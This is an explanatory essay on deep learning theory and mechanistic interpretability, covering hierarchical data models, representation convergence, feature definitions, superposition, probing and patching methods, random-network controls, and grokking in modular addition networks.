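These regularities don't explain why deep networks do better than shallow ones. Cagnetta and colleagues make the same objection to the usual assumptions in statistics. If the data have few effective dimensions or the answer changes smoothly, a kernel method can exploit this without learning features. If the answer depends on a few combinations of the inputs, one intermediate layer is enough. Hierarchy in the data is a more promising explanation. A face consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, which consist of edges and curves, and a sentence consists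 of phrases, which consist of words.

### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta and colleagues designed an artificial classification task with this structure, simple enough to analyse. In one version there are eight classes and eight symbols at each level. Every class, and every symbol above the lowest level, has eight "synonyms", which are pairs of symbols from the level below that can replace it. The researchers choose these rules at random and then keep them fixed. They generate an example as follows:

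1. Choose a class and replace it with one of its eight pairs, which gives two symbols.
2. Replace each of the two symbols with one of its own eight pairs, which gives four.
3. Do the same again, which gives eight. These eight symbols are the input.

The network has to work out the class from the eight symbols. No pair can stand for two different things, so there is always one correct answer. In general, let n_c be the number of classes, m the number of synonyms, s the number of symbols in each group and L the number of levels. Each input then has d = s^L symbols, and there are n_c × m^((d−1)/(s−1)) possible inputs.

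Networks with one intermediate layer needed a number of examples proportional to this total, even to bring their error down to 70% of the error from guessing. Networks with more layers than the task has levels needed only about

P* = n_c × m^L

examples to bring it below 10% of the error from guessing. With eight classes, eight synonyms and groups of two, this gives:

| Levels | Symbols in the input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
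|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 280 trillion | 32,768 |

Deep networks need so few examples because they can discover the synonyms separately. Two pairs that stand for the same symbol appear equally often in each class, so a learner could identify them by counting. Since the rules are random, pairs that stand for different symbols usually differ in how often they appear in a class. In the three-level version, the typical difference is about 35%. With P examples, each pair appears about P/512 times at a given position in a given class, so chance alone changes the count by a fraction of about √(512/P), which is also about 35% when P is 4,096. With far fewer examples, the network can't tell the real differences from chance.

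Once a network treats synonyms alike, it has in effect replaced eight symbols with four, and it can repeat the process until it reaches the class. To check that networks do this, Cagnetta and colleagues exchanged synonyms in the input and measured how much the activations changed. At about the training-set size where test error fell, exchanging the lowest-level synonyms stopped affecting activations from the second layer on. Deeper layers became insensitive to exchanges at higher levels. The network generalises in this task because it has learned the hidden symbols, which are the closest thing here to concepts.

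Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers chose rules that removed the correlations between pairs and classes, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Deep networks in the lazy regime, where features stay fixed, were also subject to the curse of dimensionality. Learning therefore required correlations between pairs and classes, enough layers, and features that could change.

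The proof covers only a simplified network that takes one pair as input and is trained for one step of gradient descent. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) is a later paper on proving that deep networks can learn the whole hierarchy.

The formula is harder to apply to real images. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 might have three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms. With ten classes, a network would then need between 1,250 and 33,750 examples, which is comparable with what modern networks need. But nobody has counted the levels or synonyms in photographs. With four levels and 15 synonyms, the network would need about 506,000 examples, ten times the size of the dataset. The estimate shows that hierarchy could make image recognition learnable, but it is too flexible to test whether hierarchy does so.

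### Comparison with real language

Real sentences vary in length, can be ambiguous and use some constructions far more often than others. Later versions of the model add these properties. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) makes some rules much more common than others, as in Zipf's law. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) mixes groups of two and three symbols, so a sentence with three levels can have 8 to 27 symbols, and some sentences have two valid structures.

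The closest comparison with real text is the 2026 theory of scaling exponents by Cagnetta and colleagues, which also depends on when correlations can be distinguished from chance. But the theory doesn't use synonyms or trees, so its success supports the idea that detectable correlations limit learning without showing that language has the structure of the random hierarchy model.

The text was also less regular than the theory assumes. In Wikipedia articles, the correlation between words fell with distance at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at a different rate beyond that. It also had an unexplained peak at around ten tokens. The researchers used the short-distance rate because their models had too little data to use correlations at longer distances.

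Some learned concepts can also be traced to simple statistics. Language models represent the months of the year as points arranged roughly in a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains this by how often months appear near each other in text. Relative to chance, that frequency depends almost entirely on how many months apart they are, so January and February behave like July and August. The paper proves that this leads to a circle in word embeddings, simple models that give each word a list of numbers using only counts of word pairs. The main patterns in the counts are waves that repeat once a year, so month t gets the coordinates cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12), which trace a circle. The same theory predicts that years, which don't repeat, form an open, rippled curve.

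The predictions matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activity of large language models. The circle survived when Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose use changes with the season. This is some of the best evidence that the arrangement of a learned concept comes from the data, though for large language models the match has been observed but not proved.

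### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

If concepts come mainly from the data, networks with different designs should learn similar ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went further and proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They compared 78 image models and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of image models.

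Huh and colleagues compared language models with image models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that the image model represented most similarly, did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many items the lists shared. The best score was 0.16, or an average of 1.6 items out of ten. With 1,024 pictures, chance would give about 0.01. The agreement is therefore well above chance but far from complete, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or an important difference.

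Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why neural networks converge on similar representations: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are better at finding the best representation, and networks prefer simple solutions. They also prove that, in an idealised world, models that learn which observations occur together will learn the same similarities between events, whether they observe images or text. In a test with real data, they recovered similar arrangements of colours from neighbouring pixels in photographs and from words in text, and both resembled human perception. The proof requires every observation to contain full information about the event behind it, which captions and photographs do not, though more detailed captions did increase the agreement between language and vision models.

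Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the apparent convergence depends on how one measures it. Many measures give positive scores even for unrelated representations, and the scores rise when models have more neurons per layer. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, recalculating the best match many times, and counting only similarity above the level that chance would rarely exceed. For 204 pairs of models, they then checked how closely each measure followed the capability of the language model:

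| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (overall pattern of similarities) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (overall shape) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Capable models increasingly placed the same items close together, but not the same distance apart, so Gröger and colleagues concluded that convergence is local.

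In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once, because the local measure considered only which items were neighbours, while the global ones also depended on distances. They therefore linked all the items into a network with the smallest possible total length for each model, and counted how many links two models shared. This global measure also rose with capability after the correction. When they required the lengths of the links to match as well, the trend weakened at both scales. They concluded that models converge on which items are related and much less on exact distances. However, their global measure partly overlaps with the local one, because the shortest network always links each item to its nearest neighbour.

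The evidence suggests that representations match partly, but not fully, across networks. The data seem to determine much of what a network treats as similar, while the network or its training affects how it arranges those similarities. This suggests that a network's concepts can't be derived from the data alone, but also aren't just accidents of its design and training run.

Even perfect agreement between networks would not show that they had discovered reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that models might share spurious correlations, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but sees no reason to infer a deeper reality from it. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers tend to build models that imitate people. Knowing which patterns in the training data produce a concept would be enough to explain where it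 comes from.

### A theory of data or a theory of networks?

Some sceptics say we need a theory of data, not of deep learning. The best argument for this view is that details of the network often matter little. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Lavie and colleagues fitted polynomials with more parameters than examples and varied how strongly the fit favoured low-degree curves. Test error stayed low over a wide range of settings, so a model's built-in bias apparently doesn't have to match the data exactly.

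Simon and colleagues reply that we need both, and the experiments support them. In the random hierarchy model, deep networks that learned features succeeded on the same data where shallow and lazy networks failed. On related data, *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) finds that convolutional networks could learn from fewer examples than transformers because they apply the same weights at every position.

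Researchers understand the data less well than the training process, because they have equations for training but no comparable description of photographs or text. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their open problems, and ask whether a small set of statistics might be enough to predict what a model learns. Such statistics would still have to be combined with facts about the network. A complete description of ship photographs, for example, would include both hulls and water but would not show which one a classifier will use.

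## What does it mean for a network to have learned a concept?

Researchers have to look inside a ship classifier to find out whether it relies on hulls or on water, and they first need to decide what would count as finding "hull" there. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms a trained network uses, has no agreed criterion for this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a satisfying formal definition of a feature as "elusive", even though the field's most popular methods are designed to find features.

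### Four definitions of a dog detector

Suppose researchers are looking for a dog detector in a network that classifies photographs. At least four definitions of a feature are in use, and they can come apart:

| A feature is... | What researchers might find | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What a neuron responds to | A neuron that is very active for photographs of dogs | It is just as active for the fronts of cars |
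| A direction in activation space | A weighted sum of 50 neurons that is high for dogs and low for everything else | Later layers may ignore it |
| A variable whose change alters behaviour in the expected way | Activity whose removal stops the network answering "dog" | It may encode fur, so removing it also affects cats |
| A property that a person can name | Activity that is strongest for 20 photographs, all of dogs | It may respond to leads, which all 20 dogs are wearing |

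A neuron that responds to both dogs and cars is polysemantic. Neurons like this led many researchers to give up the first definition, though in 2026 researchers were again disputing how common they are.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network, such as a neuron, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. An experiment can show that a pattern of activity affects the network's behaviour without showing which property of the input the pattern represents.

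In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three ways to define a feature. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes anything a network learns before we do, such as an unknown chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. They preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to test on the network one actually has.

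The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) combines several of these ideas. It defines a feature of a concept as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts the concept and causally affects how the network expresses it. This would exclude a direction that later layers don't use. But the survey notes that a network may use many such structures for the same concept.

A feature's description is an unreliable guide to what the network has learned. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined features that sparse autoencoders extracted from a language model and found no consistent way to tell from a feature's description whether the feature would behave as expected.

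### Concepts as directions

Most current methods rely on the second definition. The activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons are a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in this space, and the network represents several concepts together by adding their directions. In a two-neuron example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so the network represents "dogs jump" as their sum, [2.6, 1.5].

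Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect networks to represent concepts as directions. Neurons compute weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer needs only one step to pick out a concept that has its own direction. Reading a more complicated code would take several layers.

The evidence depends heavily on which concept researchers look for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes experiments on a network that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers used weighted sums of the network's activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece, and were right 62–75% of the time. When they instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, they were right 99% of the time. Had they tried only the first description, they might have concluded that the network does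 not represent the board linearly.

Some concepts cannot be represented by a single direction. The months form a circle, which needs two dimensions, and one older type of language network encodes a token's position in concentric layers. Linear structure can also depend on the training data. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that language models related countries to their capitals linearly, but not companies to their chief executives. Such linear relations tended to appear when the training text often mentioned the two items together.

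These exceptions refute the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions. The weak form, that they represent some features this way, has plenty of support but is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis in order to justify a method. They propose testing one case at a time. A researcher chooses a model M, a layer l, a feature f, a dataset and a tolerance ε, and the claim is true if there are weights W and b for which

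average error of (W · a(x) + b) as a prediction of f(x) ≤ ε

where a(x) is the layer's activity for input x. This makes the claim testable, but a result for one model and layer then says little about another. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly concludes that there is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

### More features than dimensions

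A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model presumably has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks fit in the extra concepts by using directions that overlap slightly. This would also explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, since each neuron would contribute to many directions.

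The smallest useful case has three features and two neurons. Place the features' directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature back, multiply the activity by its direction, add up the results and replace a negative total with zero:

| Features present | Activity | Totals | Read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
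| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single feature exactly, because that feature's overlap with the others is negative and the last step removes negative values. When two features are present, the network recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out.

The triangle is worthwhile only when the features are rare enough. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p. The triangle's average squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give two features a neuron each and always guess p for the third, which has an error of p(1 − p). The two options are equally good at p = 1/3, and the triangle is better below that. If each feature is present 5% of the time, the triangle's error is 0.004, compared with 0.048 for dropping a feature. If each is present half the time, the triangle's error is 0.56, compared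 with 0.25.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements. They generated lists of numbers in which each entry, standing for a feature, was usually zero, and trained a small network to squeeze the list into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Some features counted more than others towards the loss. With five features and two dimensions, the results were:

- When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest.
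- When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions.
- When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Without the step that removes negative values, the same network never stored more features than it had dimensions. In further experiments, features switched abruptly between having no direction, sharing a dimension and having one to themselves. The networks could also compute the absolute values of features in superposition.

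These experiments showed that superposition can occur and gave a convincing account of why. But the researchers had chosen the features themselves, and they wrote that it was "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unresolved whether the superposition hypothesis is true of large models or merely useful.

A network could store many more concepts than it can work with at once. The number of nearly perpendicular directions, each of which can represent a feature, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of tasks, computing m outputs in superposition takes at least about √(m log m) neurons, so the number of outputs can grow no faster than roughly the square of the number of neurons.

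### Could the strong feature hypothesis be wrong?

Lee and colleagues credit the distinction between the strong and weak forms to Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Smith worried about the broader assumption that every direction a network uses stands for one thing people can understand. If that assumption were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network, and someone could check its safety by going through the list.

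Smith doubts that there is a natural list of simple concepts. "Dog", for example, could be one concept or a combination of breeds. A network that represents three colours and three shapes needs only six directions, but a method that searches for more could list all nine combinations, such as "red circle", and appear to reveal more about the network.

Some variables in a network may have no meaning outside the computation. Many computer programs, for example, keep a counter of how many times they have repeated a step. If a network did the same, researchers who label features by looking at the inputs that activate them would struggle to interpret the counter, because it corresponds to nothing in the input.

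Smith's most important argument is that a system can know something without representing it. A chess program that searches 200 moves ahead must represent the move it chooses, but it may not represent why that move is better, because the reason lies in the whole search. Likewise, finding a direction for Arabic text does not explain how the network recognises Arabic.

The argument does not show how much of any particular network such a list would miss, and today's language models have no explicit search built in. Smith accepts the weak form of the argument and works on finding features. But the argument limits what a list can establish. Finding a representation of deception would show that a network represents deception, but a network could still be able to deceive if researchers found no such representation.

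### Probes, ablation and patching

The simplest way to check whether a direction in a layer's activity represents dogs is to use a probe. Researchers record the layer's activity for photographs with and without dogs, train a linear classifier on these recordings and test it on new ones. High accuracy shows that information about dogs is available in that layer, but not that the network uses it. If most of the dogs in the photographs wear leads, the probe may be detecting leads rather than dogs.

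Researchers have to interfere with the direction to find out whether the network uses it. In ablation, they remove the activity along the direction by replacing it with, for example, zero, its average value or a value from another input. If the network stops answering "dog", the activity mattered for those photographs. If nothing changes, the conclusion is less clear, because another part of the network may have taken over. Thomas McGrath and colleagues called this the "hydra effect" in 2023. The result can also depend on which replacement value researchers use.

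Activation patching is more precise. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the network, which for the dog detector would be:

1. Run the network on a photograph of a dog and record all the activations.
2. Run it on the same scene with a cat in place of the dog.
3. Run it on the cat again, but replace the activity of one component with what it was for the dog.

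If the answer changes to "dog", that component's activity was sufficient to change it in this scene. Copying activity in the other direction tests whether that activity was necessary.

Researchers can also steer a network's behaviour by adding a direction to its activity. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on two models and five traits. Steering reliably changed behaviour as intended, but many geometrically different directions had indistinguishable effects. Successful steering is therefore useful in practice, but it does not show that the network represents the concept with that direction.

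Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such evidence using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions. Their example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Question | A positive answer shows | It does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Does this activity go together with refusal? | One can predict refusal from this layer | That this layer produces refusal |
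| Does changing the activity change how often the model refuses? | The change has an effect on the prompts tested | That this is the only mechanism, or that it will work on new kinds of prompt |
| For one request that the model granted, would a certain change have made it refuse? | The change would have worked in that case | Anything about other prompts, without a further model of the causes |

Critics complain that papers often describe correlational evidence in causal language. A phrase such as "the honesty feature" suggests a unique mechanism, even though the experiment may have shown only a correlation.

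### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with methods that were standard at the time. They found places in its brain that appeared to predict emotions, because they had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

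*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The researchers gave this network 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe trained on that activity predicted this better than chance. But the network had learned nothing, so neither result was evidence that it had a concept of sentiment.

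A standard statistical correction removes the chance correlations, but the probe's success is harder to correct for. A random network still turns each word into its own fixed list of numbers, so its activity contains some information about which words are present. The probe can then learn from its training examples that "awful" tends to be negative, in which case the concept comes from the probe, not the network.

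The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with random versions of itself. If B is the number of random versions and k is how many of them do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1). With 100 random versions, the results were:

| What the probe had to find | Compared with guessing | Compared with random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT | Every layer did better | No layer was distinguishable |
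| Parts of speech, in BERT | Every layer did better | Only the middle layers did better |
| Location of named places, in a small Pythia model | Every layer did better | The final layers did better |

In the test on places, the random versions kept the trained model's word embeddings, which already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this only to about 38%. Most of what a probe finds in the last layer was therefore already in the embeddings, though training the layers did add something.

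The results mean that beating random guessing is weak evidence of a learned concept. Other researchers have reported similar results for sparse autoencoders and for maps of which pixels influenced an image classifier. BERT may still have a concept of sentiment. Its advantage over the random versions grew in later layers, and the comparison might have worked better for a concept that can't be guessed from individual words.

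Causal methods can fail in the same way. In one of the strictest, researchers propose an algorithm and use a mathematical function, called the alignment map, to match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's activity. They then swap the activity matched to one variable between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

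*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, alignment maps also reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, in a task that involves working out who receives something in a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to...". The random models could not do this task, but a powerful enough map can perform the computation itself.

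Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but then the method misses anything the network encodes nonlinearly, and nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map may be. More encouragingly, Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the map may therefore be a better indication of what a network has learned than the score.

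### Several explanations for one network

Comparing a network with random versions of itself can rule out some false discoveries, but it can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit the trained network. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the available kind of evidence can't determine it, no matter how much they collect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies a yes-or-no input X to two neurons, A and B, and answers "yes" if either is on. A circuit containing only A gives the right answer for every input, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help us choose between them because they are the same size. If we switch A on when X is "no", the network answers "yes" but the circuit containing only B answers "no", so we can rule that circuit out. Switching B on instead rules out the circuit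 containing only A, which leaves only the complete circuit.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit real trained networks. They trained a network with two intermediate layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for this is "either input, but not both". Another is "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough to test every circuit by deleting everything else:

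- 85 circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.
- Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were computing, or 45,543 in total.
- When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

Most of these explanations were incompatible with each other. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the intermediate layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not bring it down to one. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

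Different circuits found for the same task may only be different descriptions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence of this in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They searched for circuits that copy a token from earlier in a sequence, using separate groups of rare and common tokens. The 75 circuits they extracted looked specialised, but connections found with one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method can detect real differences, since it did so in small networks trained to use two separate mechanisms.

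This result may not hold generally. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the circuits it found also varied across reasonable choices of analysis, but were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore can't assume that two different circuits represent different mechanisms, or that they represent the same one.

### Does there have to be one right explanation?

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the possibility that an explanation of a network doesn't need to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic entities but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets engineers predict and control a network, they may not need to know whether it is the only one.

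This is reasonable as long as the competing explanations agree on the cases of interest. But explanations that fit the same test photographs can disagree on other photographs, such as one of a ship in dry dock. To explain generalisation, researchers need to know which explanation is correct.

Most proposed remedies involve stating the question more exactly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to specify what they want to predict, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. It also asks them to report every explanation that fits, with its uncertainty, instead of picking one. This need not take much computation. Twenty random versions of the network are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and researchers can often reuse activations they have already recorded.

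Joshi and colleagues emphasise the data. If sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, no method can separate them using those texts alone. Theorists can prove that, given suitably varied examples, certain methods recover the underlying concepts, though not their order or scale. For the dog detector, the examples would need to include dogs without leads and leads without dogs. The proofs rely on assumptions about how the concepts produce the data, and these assumptions may be false for a large language model.

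Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics can make the assumptions behind interpretability explicit and explain how mechanisms form during training. They acknowledge that such a theory would be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own.

Testing more interventions can only narrow the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In the example with neurons A and B, the interventions to try are obvious. But in a large network, backup routes may operate only for some inputs, and finding the interventions that would expose them is an open problem.

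## How fully is the best-studied small network understood?

Backup routes are easier to find in a network small enough to test on every possible input. The standard example is a network that learns modular addition: adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, usually a prime. On a clock, p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. For p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others.

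The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 4 comes after 3. It has to learn how the numbers are related from the sums alone.

### Generalising long after memorising

Such tasks became popular because of a strange result. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. On division modulo 97, with half the table for training, a network got nearly every training example right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising for 100,000 steps, and its accuracy on the other half of the table became nearly perfect only after almost a million. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

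The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. When networks learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25–30% of the table, removing a further 1% lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. Networks with weight decay needed less than half as many examples as those with most other changes to training.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one of these networks computes its sums. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 30% of the sums for p = 113, or about 3,800 examples, using strong weight decay. The network soon fitted the training examples but generalised only after around 10,000 steps.

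The network had learned to turn addition into rotation. With p = 5, the sum 3 + 4 would work as follows:

1. The network places the five numbers evenly around a circle, 72° apart, and represents each by the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°.
2. It combines them using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar one for the sine. This gives the cosine and sine of 504°, which is the same direction as 144°.
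3. It scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and that direction, which is cos(2π(a + b − c)/5).

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The correct remainder, 2, gets the highest score. With p = 113, however, neighbouring numbers on a single circle are only about 3° apart, so the best wrong answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the correct one. The network widens this gap by using five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, each number is k/113 of a turn further round than the one before, so different frequencies put different numbers next to each other. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

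Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation in several ways:

- A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.
- For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity.
- Deleting everything except the five frequencies from the scores *reduced* the loss by 70%.
- Deleting the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly.

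This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the proposed mechanism is both necessary and nearly sufficient for the network's performance.

It leaves open how hundreds of imperfect neurons produce such clean scores. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains this for a simpler network with one intermediate layer, using p = 23. Each neuron settles on one frequency and adds the right cosine to every score, along with unwanted terms that depend on where its wave starts. These starting points are spread evenly, so most of the unwanted terms cancel across neurons, much as individual errors do in a majority vote. For 3 + 4, the theory predicts that an idealised version of the network would be left with relative scores of 10.5 for the correct answer, 4.75 for 6 and 8 (twice each input), and −1 for everything else.

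According to this account, the network should still work if its neurons apply a different rule after training, provided the new rule responds similarly to positive and negative sums. Accuracy stayed at 100% when He and colleagues made the neurons square their sums instead of replacing negative ones with zero, but fell to 3.6% when the neurons cubed the sums.

### What happens during the delay

Knowing the final algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did using only the five final frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training sums without them. Training had three phases:

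| Phase | Steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | The network fitted the training sums without using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | It relied on them more and more, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removed the memorised answers, and test loss suddenly fell |

The sudden improvement therefore came after a long, gradual change that the usual accuracy curves did not show. But researchers can calculate these measures only after training is over, when they know which frequencies the trained network uses. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

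Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, detected the change without using a particular network's final frequencies. In 20 runs with p = 31, they examined a 7,500-step period chosen in advance. Training loss varied by less than 8% during this period, while accuracy on new sums rose from zero to above 90%. They also repeatedly fitted a separate output layer to the network's features, using only the training sums. This layer reached 90% accuracy on new sums more than 3,000 steps before the network did, so the features were already good enough to generalise, but the network's own output layer was not yet using them well.

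### Clocks, pizzas and permutations

Other networks learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the rotation algorithm the "clock". It has to multiply cosines and sines, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that controls how much information each token takes from the others. When they fixed the attention at a constant value, the network learned a different method, which they call the "pizza".

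A pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice it lies in. Its score for each answer is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. In the example with p = 5 and k = 1, this factor lowers the correct answer's score from 1 to 0.81. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and all the scores are close to zero. With p = 59, the factor can be as low as 0.03.

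For each of the three main circles in a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. One circle alone gave 33% accuracy and all three together gave 91%, because each circle is weak on different inputs. As Zhong and colleagues allowed more attention, networks switched quite abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm.

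Many networks used neither. Among one-layer networks that got every new sum right, only 34% represented the numbers as clear circles. Among those with two to four layers, only 6% to 12% did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these networks unexplained. The best-understood network is therefore not typical even of networks that solve the same task.

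Researchers also disagree about whether clocks and pizzas are really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed neurons that share a representation as a group, across hundreds of circuits, and concluded that both kinds of network implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes this algorithm as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. With p = 59, a neuron of frequency 15 that responds to one number also responds to those four places away, since 59/15 is about 3.9. This narrows down the answer, and neurons with other frequencies narrow it further.

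Both descriptions can be correct at different levels of detail. The more abstract one shows what the networks have in common. But predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing whether it is a clock or a pizza, because only the pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

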